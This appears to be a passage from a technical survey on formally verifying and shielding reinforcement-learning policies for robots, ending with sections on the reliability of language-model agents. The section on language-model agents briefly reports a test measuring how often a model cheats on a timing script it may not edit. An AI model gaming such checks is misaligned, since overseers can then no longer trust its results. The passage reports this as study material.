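If none of the sets up to step N contains a bad state, no run can fail within N steps. Computing these sets exactly usually takes too long, so the verifier computes larger sets that contain them. A proof that uses the larger sets is still valid, but they may contain bad states that no run reaches.

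A one-dimensional example shows how quickly the extra states can accumulate. Let x be a robot's distance in metres from the middle of a corridor, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step the policy outputs a correction u = −0.5x, and the robot moves to x + u. If it starts within 1 metre of the middle, it is within 0.5 metres after one step and within about 0.03 metres after five.

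A crude verifier analyses the policy and the movement separately. It calculates that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this range to x, and places the robot within 1.5 metres of the middle. After five steps its bound is 7.6 metres. The bound grows because the method ignores how u depends on x, which is the same weakness that interval bounds have inside a network. A better verifier keeps the formula u = −0.5x and gets the exact next position, x/2. For a real neural network, it can usually only enclose u between two linear formulas, so some error remains and the next step starts from a set that is already too large.

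Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) measured this growth in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, using a simple system with two state variables, position and speed. The controller was a network with two layers of five units, trained by imitating a conventional controller rather than by reinforcement learning. The error in the table compares the area of the computed set with that of the smallest box around simulated states, so an error of 0 would mean the areas were equal.

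| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Network and movement analysed separately | 0.02 s | 654,556 |
| Analysed together, linear bounds | 0.02 s | 1,590 |
| The same, with the starting set in 16 parts | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Analysed together, slower and tighter bounds | 43 s | 207 |
| The same, with the starting set in 16 parts | 670 s | 12 |

Even the best method produced a set 13 times too large, and every method became less accurate as the number of steps grew. The tighter bounds were still good enough to prove, for a five-step run, that the system would reach a goal region without entering a forbidden one.

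Everett and colleagues also bounded the flight of a simulated quadrotor for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds, in 0.11 seconds of computing. The same computation for a model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables, took about 25 seconds. So a large number of variables does not by itself make the method impractical, but a long run may. The method assumes that the engineer knows the equations of motion and the largest possible sensor errors and disturbances.

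*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys later attempts to slow this growth. Part of the growth comes from the wrapping effect. When a verifier draws a box around a tilted or curved set, the corners of the box contain states that no run reaches, and the next step carries those states forward. Some tools therefore use curved shapes, or approximate the network by a polynomial. Most successful demonstrations have still involved small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

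Working backwards is harder with a neural network than with most systems, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero could have received any negative number. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this difficulty by using tools that analyse networks forwards. They compute a set that contains every state from which the policy leads to a given target. If the target is a crash, the robot is safe when it starts outside this set. If the target is a goal, the engineer needs a set that contains only states from which the robot will reach it. Everett and colleagues compute such sets, so an engineer can check that a robot's starting state is inside one before switching it on.

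### A crash probability for a policy that acts at random

Reachability analysis can be of little use for a policy that chooses its actions at random. Such a policy often gives every action at least a tiny probability, so its reachable set includes crashes that require a long series of very unlikely choices. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely those crashes are.

Suppose a robot's run has three states: driving, goal and crash. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal or crashes. While the robot is driving, the verifier has only a range for the probability of each next state.

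| Next state | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Goal | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Still driving | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The three probabilities must add up to 1. To find the worst case, the verifier gives as much probability as possible to a crash, which is 0.03. It then gives as much as possible to driving, because a robot that is still driving can crash later. The goal must get at least 0.10, which leaves 0.87 for driving. If cₖ is the highest possible probability of a crash within k steps, then

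c₀ = 0, and cₖ = 0.03 + 0.87 · cₖ₋₁.

This gives 0.03 after one step, 0.056 after two and about 0.17 after ten. With no limit on the number of steps, the value c satisfies c = 0.03 + 0.87c, so

c = 0.03 / 0.13 ≈ 0.23.

With the most favourable probabilities, 0.01 for a crash and 0.30 for the goal, the crash probability would be 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3%. The verifier can prove only that it is at most 23%. Narrower probability ranges would allow a tighter bound.

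In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) apply this calculation to policies trained with PPO. A real task has infinitely many states, so they first group similar ones. For each group, a solver bounds the network's outputs, which gives a lowest and a highest probability for each action. If a range is too wide, the program splits the group. It then works out which states each action could lead to and builds a larger version of the three-state table, called an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. Bacci and Parker prove that the worst-case failure probability in this model is never lower than the policy's real failure probability, provided their description of the environment is right.

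The three tasks tested were keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, driving a car without hitting the car ahead, and keeping a pole close to upright. The range of bounds in the table comes from different ways of grouping the states.

| Task | Steps | Loosest bound | Tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small set of starts | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball, large set of starts | 20 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Car | 7 | 0.62 | 0.031 |
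| Pole | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The bound of 0.63 for the ball was entirely an artifact of the method. When Bacci and Parker grouped the states into rectangles, some groups overlapped with the failure region, but when they used octagons, they proved that the policy could not fail within 20 steps. For the car, the tightest bound took 152 minutes to compute and the loosest took 29. The numbers of steps are typically the largest the program could handle in three hours.

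Runs this short can end before a crash that is already unavoidable. The car's starting range includes a gap of 3 metres and a speed 4 metres per second faster than the car ahead. The car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it would close 8 metres of gap before matching the other car's speed. From that start it will crash after about 0.84 seconds, whatever the policy does. If the bounds in the table cover that start, the seven steps must end before then. Anyone who took 0.031 as the probability that the car ever crashes would greatly underestimate the risk.

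Model checkers can also handle more complicated specifications. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter a meeting room while it is in use, and visit the break room at least once. The model checker translates such a specification into a small state machine that records which parts the robot has completed, then combines it with the model of the robot. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

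### Replacing the network with a decision tree

An engineer can train a simpler policy to imitate a neural network and verify the simpler policy instead. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with a method called VIPER. It produces a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the ball is more than 10 units from the left edge.

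The method has four steps:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the action it picks in each.
2. Train a tree on these examples, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Run the tree, record the states it visits, and add them to the examples together with the action that the network would have picked in each.
4. Train a new tree on all the examples, repeat step 3 a fixed number of times, and keep the best tree.

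Step 3 is necessary because the tree's mistakes take it into states that the network never visited. The weight in step 2 is the difference between the network's estimated return from the state and its estimate for the worst action there. This weighting keeps the tree small, because the tree does not need to copy the network closely in states where the choice of action hardly matters. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967.

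The most complete proof concerns a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball from getting past. VIPER's tree had only 31 nodes and got a perfect score in all 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it always returns there within 40 steps. The same proof would apply again after each return, so it would cover a game of any length. Both the tree and the ball's movement follow linear formulas that change only at certain boundaries, so a constraint solver could check every case.

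The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found the part of the tree responsible and added one question at the top of the tree that selected a safer action in that situation. As an alternative fix, they made the paddle slightly longer. After either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds. They could not have corrected the mistake so directly in a neural network.

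But the proof does not apply to the original network. The network handled the counterexample correctly, so this fault came from the tree. The researchers had no way to rule out that the network fails from other starts.

Replacing the network with a tree is harder in more complicated tasks. For the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than the network, 4,014 against 4,189. A tree of that size would be hard to read, but it might still be easier to verify than a network, although network verifiers have improved a lot since 2018.

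### Certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state. An engineer chooses the function so that checking a single step is enough to prove something about every later step. The corridor robot is again a convenient example, now with a disturbance w of up to 0.1 metres in either direction at each step:

x(t+1) = 0.5 · x(t) + w.

A barrier function B proves safety. It must meet three conditions:

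- B(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(s) > 0 in every bad state.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after one more step.

Suppose the robot starts within 0.5 metres of the middle and the walls are 1.5 metres from the middle. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 meets the first two conditions. It also meets the third, because a robot within 1 metre of the middle will be within 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6 metres of it after the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the robot never hits a wall. Reachability analysis would need a similar argument to cover an unlimited number of steps.

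Finding a Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a goal. V is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system reaches the goal. Without the disturbance, V(x) = x² works for the corridor robot, because halving the distance from the middle divides V by four. With the disturbance, the robot may never settle exactly in the middle, so this proof would no longer hold.

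A supermartingale extends the idea to systems that involve chance. The function M must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every bad state, and must not rise on average:

E[M(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ M(sₜ).

The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most M(s₀), the value at the start. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with 23 cents, cannot go into debt and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 23% chance of ever having a dollar. In the three-state example, M can be 1 for a crash, 0 for the goal and 3/13 for driving. With the worst probabilities, the average value of M one step after driving is 0.03 × 1 + 0.87 × 3/13 = 3/13, so M does not rise on average. This confirms the bound of about 23% without following the run step by step.

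Bastani and colleagues used a Lyapunov function to prove that a three-node tree would bring a balancing pole back to rest. Neither their original network nor the tree derived from it was stable. Both had perfect scores, but the score only required the pole to stay up. They therefore trained another tree to imitate a conventional controller, and software found a suitable function for it in 3.9 seconds. The guarantee covers all states in which the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed of rotation are each within 0.03 of their target values, which for the angle is less than 2 degrees. The proof relies on a polynomial approximation of the equations of motion.

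### Certificates that are neural networks

For more complicated systems, nobody may be able to write down a suitable function, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, penalising it whenever it breaks one of the conditions at a sampled state. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the result may still be wrong, either because the network cannot represent any valid certificate or because it meets the conditions at the sampled states but not between them.

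A solver therefore has to check the certificate by looking for any state, sampled or not, where one of the conditions fails. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training examples and retrains the certificate. The process ends when the solver proves that no such state exists, which may never happen. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe.

Marzari and colleagues say that certificate methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The solver must analyse the policy, the environment and the certificate together, although only for one step. Manganaris and colleagues count it as an advantage that these methods do not need an explicit model of the system, which is true for training a certificate from recorded runs. But those runs cover only some states, so a proof that covers every state still needs equations or guaranteed limits on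 how the system can move.

### The gap between the model and the world

The main objection to all these proofs is that they are about a model of the environment. If a real wheel slips more than the model allows, the robot can crash even though the proof is valid. Bastani and colleagues' proof that a moving pole stays up covers only ten steps of a simplified, linear model. They had no model of how the ball and paddles move in the original Pong game, so they could not try to prove that their policy always wins it.

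The objection is weaker against a counterexample than against a proof of safety. Bak and Tran assumed that the other aircraft flies straight and the sensors work well, which made collisions easier to avoid than they would be in practice. A real system must also avoid collisions under these conditions, so the collisions they found are a serious problem even though the model was simple. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would not have shown what happens when the other aircraft turns.

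Engineers can answer part of the objection by proving the property for a whole set of possible environments, called an uncertainty set. Suppose the corridor robot's steering is k times as strong as the model says. Its next position is then

x(t+1) = (1 − 0.5k) · x(t) + w.

If k is anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, a robot within 1 metre of the middle will be within 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.7 metres after one step, so the barrier function still works. If the set also includes k = 0, when the steering does not respond, the robot could move from 1 metre to 1.1 metres and the proof fails. An engineer therefore has to choose a set large enough to contain the real environment but small enough for the policy to be safe in all of it. Varying k also does not account for events such as a person stepping into the corridor.

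The ranges can also come from data. *Safety Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2022) describes building a Markov chain for a black-box policy and checking it with a model checker. If a tester estimates the chain's probabilities from recorded runs, the statistical uncertainty in each estimate can set the range for that probability in an interval model. The result holds only with a certain confidence, and only if the chain's states record everything that affects what happens next. Dong and colleagues list building an accurate chain from fewer samples as an open problem.

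The robot can also check the model while running. If the corridor robot is 0.4 metres from the middle, the model with k = 1 predicts that it will be between 0.1 and 0.3 metres away after the next step. A measurement of 0.35 shows that either an assumption or the sensor was wrong. Some monitors predict several steps ahead to give an earlier warning. Such a check can show the operator that the proof no longer applies, but it does not make the robot safe, and the warning may come too late.

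These replies make the guarantee more useful, but tests in the real environment are still needed. Marzari and colleagues still list model errors and changing environments among the field's open problems. Everett and colleagues point out that robots with cameras also need a realistic model of what the camera will record.

### Policies with memory and teams of agents

For a policy with memory, a verifier can in principle treat the contents of the memory as part of the state and compute how both change at each step. It then considers only memories that could arise from a permitted start, plus those added by over-approximation. But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. Marzari and colleagues note that turning the policy into a machine with a limited number of memory states has the same problem.

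With several agents, the verifier has to consider combinations of their states. If each of five robots can be in 100 states, the team can be in 100⁵, or ten billion. Checking the robots separately takes much less computation, but it can miss failures that arise only when they interact. For example, two robots may each follow the rule "enter the doorway if it is empty" and collide because both enter at once.

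One remedy is to give each agent a contract, which states a guarantee about its own behaviour and the assumptions about other agents that the guarantee depends on. One robot's contract might guarantee that it waits two seconds before entering, and the other's might include this as an assumption. A verifier checks each robot against its contract, then checks that the robots' guarantees satisfy each other's assumptions. Manganaris and colleagues report that nobody has yet applied this to learned policies at the scale practical robots would need.

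Researchers also lack a common way to compare these methods. Checks of single decisions have an annual competition with thousands of problems, but Marzari and colleagues found no standard set of problems for whole runs. An engineer choosing a tool must therefore rely mostly on results that each group obtained on its own examples.

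## Restraining an agent whose correctness is not proved

Of the 780 Turtlebot policies that Amir and colleagues checked, 778 broke at least one specification, and many other policies are too large for any verifier. An engineer who still wants to use such a policy can add a shield, a component that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. The engineer then has to prove that the shield works in this environment instead of proving that the policy is correct, because a shield that allows only safe actions keeps the robot safe however bad the policy is.

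### Computing which actions to block

Suppose a robot drives along a row of floor squares that ends at a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, within a range of 0 to 3. It then moves forward that many squares, and crashes if there are not enough free squares ahead. With four free squares ahead and a speed of 2, the policy speeds up. The robot moves three squares without hitting anything, but it now has a speed of 3 and one free square ahead. Even if it brakes to 2, it will hit the wall at the next step.

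A shield that looked only one step ahead would have allowed the robot to speed up. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, avoid this by working out beforehand every state from which the system can stay safe forever. They treat the problem as a game against the environment, so they call this set the winning region. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a safety specification, here that the robot never hits the wall.
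2. Build an abstract model of the environment that lists everything that could happen after each action. It needs only the details that matter for safety, here the speed and the number of free squares.
3. Start with all states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Remove every state that has no action certain to lead to another state in the set, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. While the agent runs, allow an action only if all its possible results are in the remaining set.

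In the example, the first round removes the three states in which every action causes an immediate crash. These are speeds 2 and 3 with no free squares, and speed 3 with one. The second round removes speed 3 with two free squares, because even braking leaves the robot at speed 2 with no free squares. Later rounds remove no more states.

| Free squares ahead | Speed 0 or 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
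| 0 | Safe | Lost | Lost |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Lost |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Lost |
| 3 or more | Safe | Safe | Safe |

With four free squares and a speed of 2, the shield therefore blocks speeding up but lets the robot keep its speed or brake.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement also works for a policy that has finished training. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one.

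Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, according to the model, nothing the agent did afterwards could rule out a violation. In one example, a 100-litre water tank has an inlet valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to six litres could flow in during that time, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Computing this shield took less than a second.

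Engineers can also use a shield during training, but they have to keep it afterwards. If an unsafe choice receives the reward earned by the safe action that replaced it, the agent has no incentive to avoid that choice. Penalising unsafe choices helps, but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them.

### A simple controller as the fallback

Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small tasks with discrete states. When positions and speeds vary continuously, a program cannot list every state in a table. An engineer can instead design a simple backup controller and prove, for example with a barrier function, that it keeps the system within a set of safe states.

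The safety filter in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) then needs to predict only one step ahead. If the policy's action would keep the system inside the set, the filter allows it. Otherwise the backup controller acts. Neither choice can take the system out of the set, so the guarantee covers runs of any length. For the robot on the squares, the backup controller could brake at every step, and the set would be the states marked "safe" in the table.

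Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a similar rule for a train that must stop before a point e. The train may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

where x is its position, v its speed, T the longest time until the next decision, A its acceleration and B its braking rate. The left side is the place where the train would stop if it accelerated for time T and then braked fully. At 20 metres per second, with T = 1 second and A = B = 1 metre per second squared, the train needs 241 metres.

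If the engineer can be sure of only half that braking rate, the distance rises to about 462 metres, and the shield will often make the train brake too early. Feng and colleagues use a shield that starts with a pessimistic estimate of the braking rate, measures how the train responds while it runs, and restricts the agent less as the estimate improves. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

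### Running the shield only where it is needed

Checking every decision takes computing time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this on Particle World, a simple task in which an agent moves around obstacles to a target. They trained more than 250 agents and kept the best five. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each would behave unsafely. A conventional shield prevented all collisions, but it made the computation for an episode take 31 to 40 times as long, although it replaced only 5–11% of the actions.

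Their remedy is to find out beforehand where the policy does not need a shield. The sampling program ε-ProVe divides the inputs into regions that appear safe and regions that may not be. Marabou then checks each region that appears safe, and reclassifies it if there is a counterexample. This can leave about 60,000 small unsafe regions, which would be slow to search at every step, so another program merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but the only harm is that the shield runs more often than necessary. The running agent uses the shield only when its input falls in one of the merged regions.

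The table shows how much longer the computation took with a shield than without one, for the five agents on each task. In Mapless Navigation, a robot has to reach a target in an unknown area.

| Task | Shield always on | Shield only where needed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 41–65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 21–71% |

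The preparation took about two hours per policy on Particle World, nearly all of it spent on Marabou's proofs. On Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time, so the largest savings come with only a probabilistic guarantee. Even the reduced times could be too long for a robot that must react quickly, although they are compared with a single pass through a neural network, which is very fast.

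*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends the method to robots that use large models to interpret images and instructions. No current verifier can handle such a model, so the large model passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives safety measurements, such as distances to obstacles, and picks the action. The verifier checks only the small network, but it does so for every list of numbers the large model could send, so a misread image can't invalidate the result.

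| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, existing model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Up to 2.7% of episodes broke a safety rule without the shield, and none did with it. "Certified" is weaker than "proved" here, because the method allows up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe.

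The success rate of the indoor robot with the existing model fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. A low replacement rate therefore doesn't mean that a shield is harmless to the task. A single replacement at a doorway may keep a robot from getting through.

### What happens when the model or the sensors are wrong

Suppose the floor in the first example is sometimes wet, and the robot can slide one extra square whenever it moves. The shield's table marks speed 3 with three free squares as safe. But if the robot brakes to speed 2 and slides, it uses up all three squares, and it will crash at the next step. If the model includes sliding, the shield requires two free squares at speed 2 and five at speed 3, instead of one and three. The robot is then safe on a wet floor but slower than necessary on a dry one.

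The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues offers no protection once the environment does something that the shield's model of it rules out. Their method counts that case as a win for the system, so the shield may allow any action from then on. An engineer should therefore add an alarm for such events.

If no model of the environment exists, a program can learn one from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Safety then conflicts with exploration, because the agent has to try actions to improve the model used to decide which actions are safe. In highly random environments, the designer may have to accept some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that calculates the risk of each action, such as the chance of slipping into lava from a cliff path, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen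 limit.

A shield also can't react to an obstacle that its sensors miss. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that switching to a recovery policy doesn't help against a hazard the system can't observe.

### Safe robots that do not arrive

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim, Corsi and colleagues built a shield for a robot that chooses its speed and turning angle from continuous ranges. For four agents trained normally, the shield eliminated collisions, which had occurred in 1–4% of runs, and changed the success rate by at most one percentage point.

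They also created a deliberately dangerous agent by taking away a trained agent's distance readings. The shield still received them.

| Shield for the dangerous agent | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| Collision rules and a rule against loops | 47% | 1% |
| The same, choosing the safe action with the most similar turn | 69% | 1% |

With only the collision rules, most runs that would have ended in a crash timed out instead, as the robot moved back and forth. The rule against loops stops the robot from repeating an action in the same place for a while. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to gaps between the laser beams and say more sensors would prevent them.

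Adding rules can leave the robot with no permitted action. Kim and colleagues therefore prove before use that every state has at least one action that satisfies all the rules. Testing is not enough to establish this. One version of their shield always found a permitted action in 500 test episodes, but the proof method showed that it could fail to find one in other situations.

Corsi, Kim and Fox found similar results with a physical robot. The robot reached its target in 61.1% of runs both with and without the shield. It collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none of the 18 runs with the shield. Eighteen runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since a collision rate of up to 15% is still plausible at 95% confidence.

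Some researchers try to avoid these drawbacks by changing the controller itself. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that filters added after training are often too cautious because they aren't tailored to the controller. They train the controller and its safety limits together, so the controller needs no separate filter.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing a finished controller that divides its inputs into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each. When a verifier finds a possible crash, the method works backwards to a decision that could still have prevented it, and changes the action only in the cells concerned. In the example with the wall, it would replace the decision to speed up when four free squares are left. The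 method repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and driving a car. It may find no repair, in which case the engineer still needs a shield or a different controller.

### Safety without the right goal

A shield enforces only the rules in its specification. If a shield kept the CoinRun agent from touching enemies, the agent would survive more levels but still run past the coin, so the shield would make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

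An engineer could add a rule such as "reach the target within 500 steps". To enforce it, the shield would need the target's location and, at every step, a route that gets there in time. It could then do most of the task itself, leaving the learned policy to improve only things like speed or comfort.

A shield also cannot check some safety rules. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. Their shield cannot enforce this, because its distance and position sensors do not recognise glasses.

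### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for the combination of an unproved controller, a monitor and a trusted fallback. The main standard for it, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires the runtime assurance components to be as dependable as the aircraft's safety assessment demands. An appendix applies runtime assurance to a machine-learning autopilot. ASTM expects the practice to provide a way to accept complex functions that have been difficult to certify, but ASTM is a standards organisation, and regulators decide whether to accept them.

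Brat and Pai wrote a report to inform the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about runtime assurance, with recommendations for monitors and backup functions. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) examines how to assure a machine-learning system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. The 2026 report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

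In November 2025, the European aviation regulator, EASA, opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to extend them to reinforcement learning later. In 2026, EASA proposed a new version of its technical guidance that addresses reinforcement learning, including operations with no human present, and invited comments until 12 August.

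None of these documents is a binding rule for accepting a reinforcement learning controller on the basis of a verified fallback. The ASTM standard helps developers organise their safety case, but they still have to convince the regulator that the monitor will detect danger in time and that the fallback will work from that point.

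## Agents built on language models

Many agents now use a large language model as their policy. A program around the model, called the harness, passes a request to the model and carries out the commands the model writes, which may search the web, edit files, change a customer's booking or move a robot arm. The terms used for the Turtlebot still apply. The observation is the conversation so far, an action is a message or command, and an episode is one attempt at a task. But the network is far larger, its inputs are sentences and images, and reinforcement learning is only one stage of its training.

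### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. They then train it on examples of good behaviour, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists instructions paired with responses, human preference data, and examples of tool use. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. On a programming task, the grader may only run a set of tests, so those tests have to cover everything the designer intended.

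An agent's failure can come from any of these stages. The model may have picked up a false belief from the original text or a bad habit from the examples. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces Gemini's safety-related behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning. One of its tests measures how often the model cheats when told to speed up an algorithm timed by a script that it may not edit. A developer who suspects that reinforcement learning caused such cheating can check by running the same test on copies of the model saved before and after each stage. The harness or an unclear request may also be at fault.

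### The chance that every attempt succeeds

Language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Evaluators therefore report pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. They also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k succeeds. If attempts are independent and task i succeeds with probability ρᵢ, then

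pass^k = average of ρᵢᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − ρᵢ)ᵏ.

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both measures.

| Agent | One attempt | All of 8 succeed | At least one of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first figure of 43% is 0.9⁸. The second agent's owner should find out which tasks always fail and give them to someone else.

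Judging an agent by its best attempt makes sense only if someone can recognise that attempt and discard the others. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent using GPT-5 improved on existing machine learning methods in only one of 15 runs, but that run beat the solution in a published paper. A researcher can keep that one result, while a shop whose agent issues refunds needs consistent success, because bad attempts have already paid out money.

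To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, this gives 9/45 = 0.2, though an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 0.43 chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The formula is still right on average, because such an agent succeeds in all ten runs about a third of the time and then scores 1, which offsets the lower scores.

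More runs of the same tasks can't replace more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average success rate into two parts:

variance = (τ² + average of ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)/N) / M,

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs of each, and τ² the variance of the success probabilities between tasks. With 100 tasks and one run each, both agents in the table have a standard error of 3 percentage points. With five runs each, it falls to 1.3 points for the first agent and stays at 3 for the second, whose results are the same every time.

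### Why the same request succeeds and then fails

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer, using a set of tasks called OSWorld. One agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On the roughly 42% of tasks in between, whether it succeeded on a given attempt was a matter of chance.

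An obvious remedy is to remove the randomness by having the model always pick its most likely next token. With this change, the share of tasks completed in all three of three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, both smaller models, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three were still inconsistent, since the computer they operated did not behave identically each time. Cosmetic changes to the screen also affected some agents, lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 61.2% to 55.7%, though Kimi's hardly changed.

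Agents were more reliable when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote each request to state what the automatic checker would look for. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from a mismatch between how the agent interpreted the request and what the checker tested. Ordinary users cannot clarify their requests as easily, because they have no checker to consult and may not know what they left out.

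### Are newer agents more reliable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but the study left out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that tools returned.

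They calculated twelve measures from these runs, in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changes, the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, and safety. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

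The slow progress is partly a result of how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For a task with success rate p, their score is

(2p − 1)²,

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task scores 0.64 both before and after, although its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 1 in 100,000 to 59%. The definition is deliberate, since they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. But a buyer who wants the job done every time should look at pass^k, and could see large gains where this score shows none.

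The overall score rightly leaves out safety, because a high safety score can hide rare catastrophes. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks gets 0.99.

### Retries by an agent that remembers

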